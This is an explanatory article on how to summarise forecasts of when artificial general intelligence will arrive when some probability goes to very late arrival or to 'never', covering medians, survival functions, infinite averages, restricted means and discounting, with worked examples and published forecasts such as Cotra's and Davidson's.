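# Summarizing forecasts of when AGI will arrive when it may arrive very late or never

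## What an arrival-date forecast contains, and where "never" fits in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually called "AI timelines", and the public often sees only a single year. A full forecast assigns some probability to the next few years, some to each decade after that, and often some to a long right tail, which means probability spread thinly over dates far later than the middle of the forecast. Many forecasters also leave some probability for AGI never arriving. That probability makes the average date infinite and the median later, and quoting a single year hides it. People who use these forecasts disagree about what to report instead, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions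 from probability theory.

### The milestone

Every date forecast is about some event, here called the milestone, and the choice of milestone can matter more than anything else in the forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used two other milestones. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, the median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labor", which requires the economy to deploy the machines, the median was 2116.

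The same thing happens on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events and are scored for accuracy. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked its users to forecast a comparatively easy milestone, and in October 2025 their estimate was October 2027. Their median for a stricter "general AI system" was June 2033.

People may also not recognise the milestone when it comes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, as Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*,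 but by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Nobody could therefore check a date given without a stated milestone.

With a definition in place, let T stand for the arrival date:

T = the first year in which the milestone's criteria hold, and T = ∞ if they never hold.

Writing "never" as infinity is only a convention. It places "never" after every calendar year so that one variable can cover all the outcomes.

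### A curve, with an example

The basic content of a forecast is its cumulative probability, the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of a given year t:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

The curve of F against the years can rise or stay flat but never fall. Forecasters rarely draw the whole curve. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the series to which the 2023 survey belongs, each respondent gave three year-probability pairs for a milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the fitted distributions into one cumulative curve. Press reports and summaries give only one or two points on the curve. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the Metaculus forecast for AGI as of February 2026 as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

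Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives. If it does arrive, she thinks the chance that it arrives by 2027 is 0%, rising to 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 75% by 2075, 90% by 2150, and 100% by 2500, and increasing linearly between those dates. Her overall probability of arrival by each date is that figure multiplied by the 80% chance that the milestone arrives at all.

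| By the end of | Probability, if the milestone ever arrives | Overall cumulative probability | Probability that it has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2035 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 2045 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2075 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2150 | 90% | 72% | 28% |
| 2500 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The last column is the survival function, a term from medicine and engineering, where statisticians track how many patients are still alive or how many machines still work after a given time:

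S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t).

This forecast's survival function levels off at 20%, the probability that AGI never arrives, whereas in textbook examples it usually falls to zero because every patient eventually dies. Equivalently, the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 80% in 2500 and stays there. In general, the cumulative curve levels off at 100% minus the probability of never.

That ceiling has a consequence for quantiles, which read the curve in the other direction. A quantile starts from a probability p and returns a year:

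Q(p) = the earliest t for which F(t) ≥ p.

In the invented forecast, the 25% quantile is 2038, the 75% quantile is 2282, and the 80% quantile is 2500. There is no 90% quantile, because there is no year by which the forecaster is 90% confident that AGI will have arrived. The only answer she could give for her "90% date" is "never".

Published tables can blur the difference between a very late arrival and no arrival. The research institute Epoch AI summarises older forecasts in a group of pages that includes *Grokking semi-informative priors*. One of those forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive by analogy with the computation in the human brain. Epoch AI lists its probabilities of arrival as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and its quantiles as 2031 for 10%, 2052 for the median and ">2100" for 90%. A reader cannot tell from ">2100" whether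 the 90% year is 2110, or 2400, or does not exist.

### Two medians from one forecast

The median is the 50% quantile, Q(0.5), the year by which arrival is as likely as not. In the invented forecast, the cumulative probability is 40% by 2045 and 60% by 2075, and 50% lies halfway between, so the median is 2060. This is the overall median, which counts "never" as later than every date.

The other median needs the idea of a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing, A, on the assumption that another, B, is true:

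P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose 2045 has ended and the milestone has not arrived. The invented forecast gave that a 60% chance, and gave a 20% chance to arrival between then and 2075, so the chance of arrival by 2075 is now 20/60, or one in three. Forecasters also publish conditional probabilities like this. Epoch AI reports an older estimate by Tom Davidson, who put the probability of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it yet, at 8%. By the same arithmetic, the probability of "never" grows as the years pass without an arrival. It starts at 20%, reaches 33% if the milestone has not come by the end of 2045, and 71% if it has not come by 2150. It grows even if the forecaster learns nothing else, because the earlier dates have been ruled out.

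Now take as the condition that the milestone arrives at some date or other:

P(T ≤ t | T is finite) = F(t) / 0.8.

This is the second column of the table, and it passes 50% in 2045. The median conditional on AGI ever arriving is therefore 2045, fifteen years before the same forecaster's overall median of 2060. Someone who hears only "2045" will probably take it as the even-odds year, although the forecaster thinks AGI more likely than not to be still missing by then. "2060" is the correct even-odds year, but someone who hears only that date cannot tell whether the forecaster expects slow progress or doubts that AGI will come at all.

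Published forecasts sometimes report conditional medians. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in which year this would happen if it did. The experts' headline year of 2050 is their answer to the second question, so it is conditional on that agreement occurring before 2100.

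### What "after 2100" can hide

Many forecasts stop at a fixed year and put all the remaining probability into a single "later" category. In the invented forecast, AGI has a 64% chance of arriving by 2100. The remaining 36% combines a 16% chance that it arrives after 2100 with a 20% chance that it never arrives, and a reader who saw only the 36% could not recover that split.

People can mean different things by the probability they put in such a box. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, users entered their probabilities for human-level AGI in an online tool whose range ended on 1 January 2100. According to the instructions, the share above that date "also includes 'never'". Ethan Perez put 15% there, made up of 5% for each of three possibilities: researchers might not find the right insights by 2100, they might find them but lack the computing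 power, or he might have overlooked something, such as the usual tendency of projects to overrun. Most of that sounds like delay. Tim Dettmers, who works on the hardware side of deep learning, thought AGI physically impossible on classical computers. The only route he saw was quantum computing, and his probability for it peaked around 2035 to 2037, with nothing afterwards. He redrew his graph after a friend advised him to move the probability of AGI not happening to "after 2100", so his entry there stood for a physical barrier.

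Other answers in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* openly mixed late arrival with no arrival. Ben Pace put 15% beyond 2100 to cover both a stable world in which nobody builds AGI for a long time and a catastrophe that ends AI research. One forecaster separated the outcomes in a note, giving 26% to arrival after 2100 and 52% to no arrival, mostly because of human extinction or the end of a simulation in which we live. Without that note, readers would have seen only 78% after 2100 and might have thought the forecaster expected AGI in the 2200s. When users combined the forecasts, weighted by votes, about a fifth of the probability lay after 2100, but the combined curve cannot show how much of that fifth was "never".

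"Never" can cover very different futures. Another participant assumed that AGI meant a single agent able to plan and pursue goals. He would therefore have said that AGI never arrives in a world where separate AI services, none of them broadly competent, do most useful work. His 15% for "never" included both that world and one where a disaster wrecks our ability to invent things.

Metaculus handles late outcomes with what it calls an open upper bound. In a copy from February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median in April 2030, 25% and 75% quantiles in October 2026 and April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability beyond December 2199. Showing that 1.7% is better than leaving it out, but it doesn't distinguish arrival in 2250 from no arrival at all. The site's rules also combine late and never when a question ends. Metaculus resolved a question about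 when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly as "> March 29, 2022", because no booster had flown by that upper bound. The answer would have been the same if the first flight had come a day later or if SpaceX had abandoned the rocket.

Some questions also end without an answer. Metaculus marks a question "Ambiguous" when the truth is too uncertain to settle, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. Neither verdict gives a date or means "later than the upper bound".

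This has already happened with an AI milestone. The Loebner Prize was a competition based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation. In September 2021, five people answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Their median forecast was July 2031, with a 0.5% probability of a date after 2100. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 27 October 2021. The competition had last run in 2019, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a LessWrong post. The forecasters had put all their probability on dates before, within or after the question's range, so none of it covered what happened.

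Metaculus does not score questions that resolve as Ambiguous or Annulled, so forecasters there can ignore those outcomes without hurting their scores. In effect, the published curve assumes that the question will have an answer, which is a substantial assumption for AGI. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI still requires a test equivalent to the Loebner silver prize, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that people might disagree about whether a broader definition had been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording avoids some of this problem by making agreement among its panelists the milestone, but its panelists are then forecasting an opinion rather than a capability.

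A permanent dispute over whether the milestone has arrived does not belong under "never". Counting "never" as later than every date is reasonable because the milestone is then absent in every year. In a dispute, the milestone may have arrived long ago on one reading of the criteria and not at all on another, so no single position among the dates is correct. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously has to give it its own share of the probability or tighten the definition until that share is negligible. The invented forecast defines its milestone clearly enough that everyone would know whether it had arrived, so its 20% covers only futures in which it never does.

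## The average date: why it is infinite, and which averages can replace it

People often say they have "a ten-year timeline" without saying which feature of their forecast the ten years describes. Someone used to statistics might assume it is the average, the usual one-number summary of an uncertain quantity. Unlike medians, averages add up. If one stage of a project takes four years on average and the next takes six, the whole project takes ten on average, regardless of the details of the two forecasts. But the average wait for AGI is usually infinite. The survival function S(t), the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t, shows why.

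### The average wait is an area

Let W be the wait in whole years from today. The wait grows by one for every year that starts without AGI, so the average wait is the sum of the probabilities that each year starts without it:

E[W] = P(W > 0) + P(W > 1) + P(W > 2) + …

With time measured continuously, the sum becomes the area under the survival function:

E[W] = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

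If the probability q that AGI never arrives is above zero, the average is infinite. The survival function never falls below q, so the first h years contribute at least q × h years to the average, and this grows without limit as h increases. If q is 20%, the first thousand years contribute at least 200 years and the first million contribute at least 200,000. Even if q is 0.1%, the first million years contribute at least 1,000.

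The average arrival date is infinite only under the convention adopted earlier, which treats "never" as an arrival date of infinity. Without that convention, a world in which AGI never arrives has no arrival date. An average needs a value for every possible outcome, so it would be undefined.

When a programmer simulates AI progress, the average date depends on how she records the runs where AGI never arrives. If she leaves the date blank, many spreadsheets will skip those cells and return a plausible year that describes only the runs where AGI arrives. Entering infinity would make the average infinite, so she would notice the problem immediately.

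Infinite averages are also useless for comparison. A forecaster who gives "never" a 1% chance and one who gives it 90% have the same infinite average wait. The number of years a treaty would add to that wait is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

An infinite average is occasionally the correct answer. Suppose a government promises to spend $1 million a year on an AI monitoring office until AGI arrives. If there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, there is a 20% chance that the spending never ends, so the expected total, ignoring interest, is infinite. But no government could keep that promise, and few real decisions depend equally on every future year.

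### An infinite average with no probability of never

A forecaster can be certain that AGI will arrive eventually and still calculate an infinite average wait. This happens in a model from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards learned only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what that person should believe about the arrival date.

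Davidson started from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after N sunrises in N days the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to AI, with each year as a trial and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036. It also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considered this far too optimistic, so he kept the imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, and added many more virtual failures.

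Let k be the number of failures so far, real and virtual together. With one virtual success, the next trial fails with probability k/(k + 1). If it does fail, the count rises to k + 1, so the trial after that fails with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), and so on. Almost everything in the product cancels:

P(no arrival in n more trials) = k/(k + 1) × (k + 1)/(k + 2) × … × (k + n − 1)/(k + n) = k/(k + n).

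If k = 100 and there is one trial a year, the probability of no arrival falls to 50% after 100 years, to 10% after 900 and to 1% after 9,900. It keeps falling towards zero, so the probability that AGI never arrives is zero. The average wait is still infinite, because it equals the area under this curve, which grows without limit. The first thousand years contribute about 240 years to the average, the first ten thousand about 460, and the first million about 920. Each further tenfold extension adds about 230. The total grows far more slowly than it does when there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives.

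The average wait is infinite in this model because we don't know how hard AGI is. If the yearly chance of success were known to be p, the average wait would be 1/p years, which is finite. But p is unknown, and it may be so close to zero that the wait is enormous. These tiny values of p make the average of 1/p over all possible values infinite.

The number of virtual successes controls how much probability the model gives to those tiny values. In an example from Epoch AI, the chance of success starts at 1/100 and 100 trials then fail. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110, because ten virtual successes express more confidence that AGI isn't extremely hard. The average wait is finite only when there is more than one virtual success. If the first year's chance is 1/100, moving from one virtual success to two cuts the median wait from 99 years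 to 83 and the average from infinity to 199 years. Davidson prefers values between a half and one, all of which make the average infinite. He also regards this as the least important of his inputs, so the average depends on an assumption that makes little difference to the probabilities for this century.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had earlier proposed a similar curve in *Predicting AGI*. They used a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a longer wait falls as a power of time, and justified it partly by Laplace's rule. Their milestone was the moment when researchers can see clearly how much work remains before AGI, which they compared to an aircraft starting to taxi. A Pareto distribution has an infinite average if the power is one or less. After many failures, Davidson's model behaves almost like a Pareto distribution whose power equals the number of virtual successes.

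Preparing for early arrival still matters when the average date is infinite. *New Paper*, a notice from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports the work's conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. In the example with k = 100, the chance of arrival within ten years is 9%. A bell curve centred on 100 years, with a standard deviation of 30, would put it at about 0.1%.

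### What Davidson's settings imply

Besides using calendar years as trials, Davidson ran the model with a trial defined as a 1% increase in either the total AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years, or the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He then combined the versions and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* summarises the results as about a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. The table shows his inputs beside these results. Its last row applies the formula above to calendar years only.

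| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on 1956 as the starting point, rather than a later one | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
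| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| AGI by 2100, calendar years only | 7% | 18% | 33% |

The last row is easy to check. In the central case there are 299 virtual failures and 64 real ones, so k is 363. Eighty years remain from the end of 2020 to the end of 2100, so the chance of arrival in that time is 80/(363 + 80), or 18%, which matches Davidson's figure for calendar years. Rapid growth in researchers and computation raises the estimate because more trials happen each year, while giving some probability to AGI being impossible lowers it.

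The first-year probabilities are judgements. Davidson thought that an ambitious goal of a serious scientific field deserved at least a 5% chance of success within 50 years, which implies a first-year probability of about 1/1000. He set an upper limit of about 1/100 because technologies that transform work and society, such as those of the Industrial Revolution, are rare. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, so his 20% is a starting point from 2021 that anyone would now have to revise to account for the systems built since. It is still a clear example of a published forecast with an infinite average, because either the 10% weight on impossibility or the long tail would make the average infinite by itself.

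Davidson also published the far end of that tail. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and one virtual success, 3% of the probability remains after 10,000 years of effort. With half a virtual success, 12% remains. (From 150,000 years onwards his figures for one virtual success are ten times smaller than his formula gives. The table has 0.02% where the formula gives 0.2%.)

The tail is much heavier when a trial is a 1% increase in total research. While the number of researchers grows exponentially, these increases come at a steady rate. Once the number levels off, each increase takes longer than the last. Davidson calculated what would happen if growth continued until 2100 and then stopped. At 4.3% growth a year, the median is between 10,000 and 20,000 years of effort, and 41% of the probability remains after 1.2 million years. At 12.9% growth, there is a 60% chance of AGI within the first 150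 years of effort, but 28% of the probability remains after 1.2 million years. The model still implies that AGI arrives eventually, but for any human purpose that 28% can be treated as the probability that it never does.

### How a falling hazard creates "never"

The hazard is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived before. Forecasters often find it natural to think this way. They might put the chance for next year at 8% and then expect it to decline, perhaps because investment will slow or because each year of failure suggests the problem is harder than it looked. The rate of decline determines how much probability they have put on "never", even if they have not thought about it.

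The link is the total hazard, added up over all future time:

P(never) = exp(−∫ h(t) dt).

If the total hazard is infinite, exp(−total) is zero and AGI is certain to arrive. If the total is finite, there is some probability that AGI never arrives. Suppose a forecaster starts the hazard at 8% a year and has it decline by 5% a year. The total is then 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, so the forecast implies a probability of never of exp(−1.6), about 20%, even though the forecaster didn't estimate that probability directly. (This treats time as continuous. Yearly steps of 8%, 7.6%, 7.22% and so on give 19.5%.)

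The next table compares three forecasts that all start with a hazard of 8% a year. In the last, the hazard after t years is 1/(12.5 + t), the same kind of decline as in Davidson's calendar-year model.

| Hazard after the start | Median wait | Not arrived after 100 years | Not arrived after 1,000 years | Probability of never | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 8% | 8.7 years | 0.03% | practically 0% | 0% | 12.5 years |
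| Declines by 5% a year | 11.4 years | 20.4% | 20.2% | 20.2% | infinite |
| Declines as 1/(12.5 + t) | 12.5 years | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0% | infinite |

These forecasts have medians within four years of each other, and nobody could use a few years of experience to tell them apart, but their averages are very different. Whether the average is finite depends on the hazard centuries from now, about which the forecaster probably has no opinion.

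Before publishing, a model builder can check the implied probability of never by adding up the hazard over all future years. If that probability looks too high, the assumed decline in the hazard is too steep, or should at least stop at some floor. Even a floor of 0.1% a year reduces the probability of never to zero, although the wait in the slow cases would still be about a thousand years.

### Averaging only the cases in which AGI arrives

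The obvious repair is to leave "never" out and average the rest. For the invented forecast from the previous section, taking the midpoint of each interval between 2027 and 2500 and weighting it by the probability that AGI arrives then, if it arrives at all, gives

0.25 × 2031 + 0.25 × 2040 + 0.25 × 2060 + 0.15 × 2112.5 + 0.10 × 2325 ≈ 2082.

So the mean given arrival is 2082, compared with an overall median of 2060 and a median given arrival of 2045. The last term in the mean depends on the forecaster's choice of 2500 as the last possible date, which she could hardly defend against 3000 or 5000. If she spreads the same final 10% from 2150 to 5000, the midpoint of that interval moves to 3575 and the mean given arrival becomes 2207, while both medians stay the same. Changing the part of the forecast she knows least about has moved the mean by 125 years. Simple averages of survey answers about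 AI can run to hundreds of thousands of years for the same reason.

The mean given arrival can also become earlier when the forecaster becomes more pessimistic. Suppose she decides that AGI will never come if it hasn't come by 2150, and moves her last interval into "never". Her forecast is now more pessimistic, because the probability of never rises from 20% to 28% and no date becomes more likely. But the mean given arrival drops from 2082 to 2055, because it no longer includes the latest dates. A reader who saw only the two averages would think that she now expected AGI sooner.

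Leaving out the cases where AGI never arrives does not always make the average finite either. In the model with k/(k + n), AGI always arrives eventually, so there are no such cases to leave out and the average stays infinite. A simulation of that model would give a finite average, because AGI arrives at a finite date in every run, but that average would tend to rise with the number of runs.

The mean date given arrival is the right quantity for some decisions. For example, someone writing safety guidance today for whoever eventually builds AGI might want to know how out of date it will be when it is needed. Worlds without AGI don't matter for that, and if the guidance loses the same amount of value each year, the average delay determines the expected loss. The forecast would still need a well-supported latest possible arrival date, which is hard to provide.

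### Counting only up to a horizon

Medical statisticians face a related problem. A trial of a cancer drug ends after, say, five years with many patients still alive, and some models include a group of patients whom the disease will never affect again. Nobody can calculate an average survival time from such data without guessing what happens after the trial. The statisticians instead report the average number of years that patients lived within the five-year window. This is the restricted mean, the area under the survival function up to a chosen horizon:

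restricted mean wait = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to h.

The restricted mean of an arrival date is the average after replacing every date past the horizon, and "never", with the horizon year. With a horizon of 2100, the invented forecast has a restricted mean of 2066, with 36% of the weight on the year 2100. With a horizon of 2200 the restricted mean is 2095, and with 2500 it is 2166. After that, each extra year of horizon adds 0.2 years, because there is still a 20% chance that AGI has not arrived. The ordinary average is infinite because the restricted mean keeps growing without limit as the horizon is extended.

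Giving the restricted mean as a year, 2066, is likely to mislead, because it looks like a prediction and changes with the choice of horizon. It makes more sense as a duration. The forecaster expects an average of 38.7 of the 73 years between the end of 2027 and the end of 2100 to pass before AGI arrives. A student who starts a 30-year career at the end of 2027 can use the same curve with a horizon of 2057. On this forecast, she would work for an average of 20.9 years before AGI. The same calculation would suit a pension scheme, a power station or anything else with a fixed life whose value depends on how many of its years come before AGI. In such cases the horizon follows from the decision, and nobody has to agree on probabilities for the distant future. Moving the post-2150 probability into "never" also leaves the figure for 2100 unchanged, because that figure depends only on the forecast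 up to 2100.

The restricted mean does not show anything beyond the horizon, which is harmless for the student but not for someone storing nuclear waste. It also does not show how widely the forecast is spread before the horizon. A person certain that AGI would arrive in 2066 would have the same restricted mean as the invented forecaster, who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035.

### Discounting the future

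A sharp horizon treats 2099 as fully relevant and 2101 as irrelevant. Discounting replaces that cliff with a gradual decline. Suppose a contract pays $1 million on the day AGI arrives. If money earns 3% interest, compounded continuously, a payment t years away is worth exp(−0.03t) of its face value today. A payment that never comes is worth nothing. The average of these values is the expected discount factor:

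D = E[exp(−rT)], with exp(−rT) = 0 if AGI never arrives,

where r is the discount rate and T is measured from today. D always lies between zero and one, so neither a long tail nor a probability of never can make it infinite.

Take a 20% chance of never and, in the other 80% of cases, a constant hazard of 5% a year. If AGI does arrive, the expected discount factor is

∫ 0.05 exp(−0.05t) × exp(−0.03t) dt = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03) = 0.625.

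Multiplying by 0.8 gives D = 0.5, so the contract is worth $500,000 today. A guaranteed payment in about 23 years would be worth the same.

With discounting, the monitoring office from earlier, which costs $1 million a year until AGI arrives, also has a finite expected cost. The expected present value of paying one unit a year until arrival is (1 − D)/r, which here is 0.5/0.03, or 16.7 units. The office's expected cost is therefore $16.7 million in present value, including the cases in which the payments never stop. The total is finite because, at 3% interest, even a payment that lasts for ever has a present value of only 33.3 times its yearly amount.

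These results depend heavily on the discount rate. If it falls to 1%, D rises to 0.67 and the equivalent certain wait is about 40 years. At 0.1%, D is 0.78 and the equivalent wait is 243 years. As the rate approaches zero, D approaches 0.8, the probability that AGI ever arrives, and the equivalent wait goes to infinity, like the ordinary average. Market interest rates can guide the choice of rate for money, but the choice for human welfare is an ethical one, and many philosophers think that a life in 2150 should count as much as a life now. Someone who agrees with them can't use this method to summarize when AGI will arrive.

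The far tail, however, hardly affects D. For the invented forecast at 3%, measured from the end of 2027, D is 0.40. Moving the last possible date from 2500 to 5000, which shifted the mean given arrival by 125 years, changes D by less than 0.0002. The change is so small because AGI in 2400 counts as practically the same as no AGI, which is reasonable for an investor but would be strange for anyone asking whether AGI is possible.

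Expected discount factors also share some of the convenience of ordinary averages. If AGI requires two consecutive stages with independent waits, their expected discount factors multiply. For example, factors of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4 for the pair, even if either stage might never finish.

Like the restricted mean, D does not measure risk. A forecaster who thinks AGI will either arrive tomorrow or never, with equal probability, has a D of 0.5, and so does one who is sure that it will arrive in 23 years. The contract is worth the same to both, but a government deciding whether to prepare this year should treat the two forecasts very differently. Counting "never" as zero is correct for the contract only because it pays nothing if AGI never arrives. A decision that affects whether AGI is prevented by choice or by catastrophe needs a separate value for each outcome.

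## The view that one median date, with "never" counted as latest, is enough

The median avoids most of the problems with averages because it depends on how much probability lies on each side of a date, not on how far away the outcomes are. A programmer can record the runs where AGI never arrives as infinity or as the year 9999, and the overall median is the same.

The median of the invented forecast is 2060, however the forecast divides the remaining probability between later dates and "never". The forecaster doesn't have to add "if AGI ever arrives" or choose a horizon or a discount rate, so people with very different purposes can all quote the same number.

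The overall median is also the date at which an even bet is fair. Suppose two people stake $100 each on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2060. On the invented forecast, each has a 50% chance of winning, and they can settle the bet when 2060 ends, because the person who bet on "later" wins even if AGI never comes. A bet at the median given arrival, 2045, counts only if AGI eventually arrives. If 2045 ends without AGI, the person who bet on "later" has to wait for it to arrive before collecting, and if it never does, nobody can ever establish that the bet was void.

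If a forecaster thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive, the overall median is a finite date, because the cumulative probability of arrival must eventually pass 50%.

### Cotra's 2052

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy is a good historical case for the median. Her milestone was transformative AI, which she described in the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

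She started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be about ten times larger. She then used trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train a model of that size. Three versions of this calculation gave central figures from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations. Her other starting points, which included all the computation performed over the course of evolution leading to the human brain, widened the range to about 22 orders of magnitude. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

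With uncertainty that wide, the latest dates would dominate an average, but the median doesn't depend on how late they are. Her median would be 2052 whether the remaining 22% probability after 2100 meant arrival in 2101, arrival in 3000 or no arrival at all.

Cotra's median of 2052 was for when training would become affordable. She used this as a stand-in for arrival because it was "something concrete that we can get a median for". She thought transformative AI might come sooner, if several specialised systems together had the same effect, or later, if developers ran short of data or training environments.

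Two years later her median was 2040. Epoch AI lists her 2022 view as 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. The 97% is weak evidence of what she thought about "never", even though it looks like a big drop in the probability of very late dates or "never". Epoch AI filled gaps in the forecasts it collected by fitting gamma distributions, which always climb to 100% eventually.

Her more recent statements are harder to compare with these. In February 2026, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked for her "modal expectation", she said that AI better than the best human experts at every remote computer task would come "probably in the early 2030s". This shouldn't be plotted as a new median beside 2052 and 2040, because he had asked for the most likely outcome, she answered with a "probably", and the milestone was different. On the blog Planned Obsolescence she had given the same milestone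 a 5% chance by the end of 2026. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. She kept her 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and thought this far more likely within three to five years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the error in the 2052 median mainly to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later model based on hers, the result was AGI in 2030. This is not evidence against using the median as a summary,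 because any other number from the same model would have had the same error.

### How the median depends on "never"

Let q be the probability of never, and let G(t) be the cumulative probability given that AGI arrives at some date. The overall curve is

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t).

The overall median is the year in which F reaches 0.5, so it is the year in which

G(t) = 0.5/(1 − q).

With q at 20%, as in the invented forecast, G has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. It goes from 50% in 2045 to 75% in 2075, so it passes 62.5% in 2060. The next table keeps that curve and changes only q.

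| Probability of never | Level that the curve given arrival must reach | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2045 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 2052 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 2060 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 2071 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 2117 |
| 50% | 100% | 2500 |
| More than 50% | over 100%, which is impossible | none |

Raising the probability of "never" from 0% to 30% delays the median by 26 years, and raising it from 30% to 50% delays it by another 429. This is partly because of the formula, in which each extra point of "never" raises the required level by half a point near q = 0 but by two points near q = 50%. The shape of the curve matters more. The curve given arrival takes 1.2 years to gain a point between 2045 and 2075, five years between 2075 and 2150, and 35 years after 2150. The two effects multiply, so the first point of "never" delays the median by about seven months, going from 40% to 41% delays it by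 seven years, and going from 49% to 50% delays it by about 69 years.

So the median doesn't depend on the far tail only as long as it falls in the part of the forecast that the forecaster has thought about. Once the probability of "never" passes 44%, the median of this forecast lies beyond 2150, where it depends on the arbitrary choice of 2500 as the last possible date. If the last date were 5000, a 45% probability of "never" would give a median of 2409 instead of 2182. If the probability of "never" is exactly 50%, a forecast whose tail goes on forever has no finite median, because G approaches 100% without reaching it.

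The same arithmetic applies to Cotra's curve. Her model estimated when training would become affordable, so it did not account for a permanent ban on AI research or a catastrophe that ends it. A reader in 2020 could have allowed for these by scaling her whole curve down. With a straight line drawn from her 50% in 2052 to her 78% in 2100, a 10% chance of a permanent stop would move the median to about 2062, a 20% chance to 2073 and a 30% chance to 2089. People who accept everything she wrote about computation can still reasonably disagree about which of these chances is right, and their medians could differ by decades as a result.

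### Forecasts that one date cannot tell apart

Two forecasts can have nearly the same median but differ widely in how much probability they give to much later dates. Epoch AI lists a median of 2060 for Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, and 2064 for a model of when it will be possible to copy a whole human brain in software. Karnofsky's forecast has 33% of its probability after 2100, while the brain model has 12%.

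The probability left after the median date covers both late arrival and no arrival, so two forecasters can share a median and disagree about whether AGI will ever arrive. In an invented example, an optimist and a sceptic both spread a 50% chance of AGI evenly over the years from 2028 to 2060. The optimist spreads her other 50% over the next 33 years, so she is certain that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2093. The sceptic thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2060, it never will. They have the same median and would accept the same even bet on AGI arriving by the end of 2060. If it hasn't arrived by then, she will still expect it within 33 years, while he will believe it is never coming.

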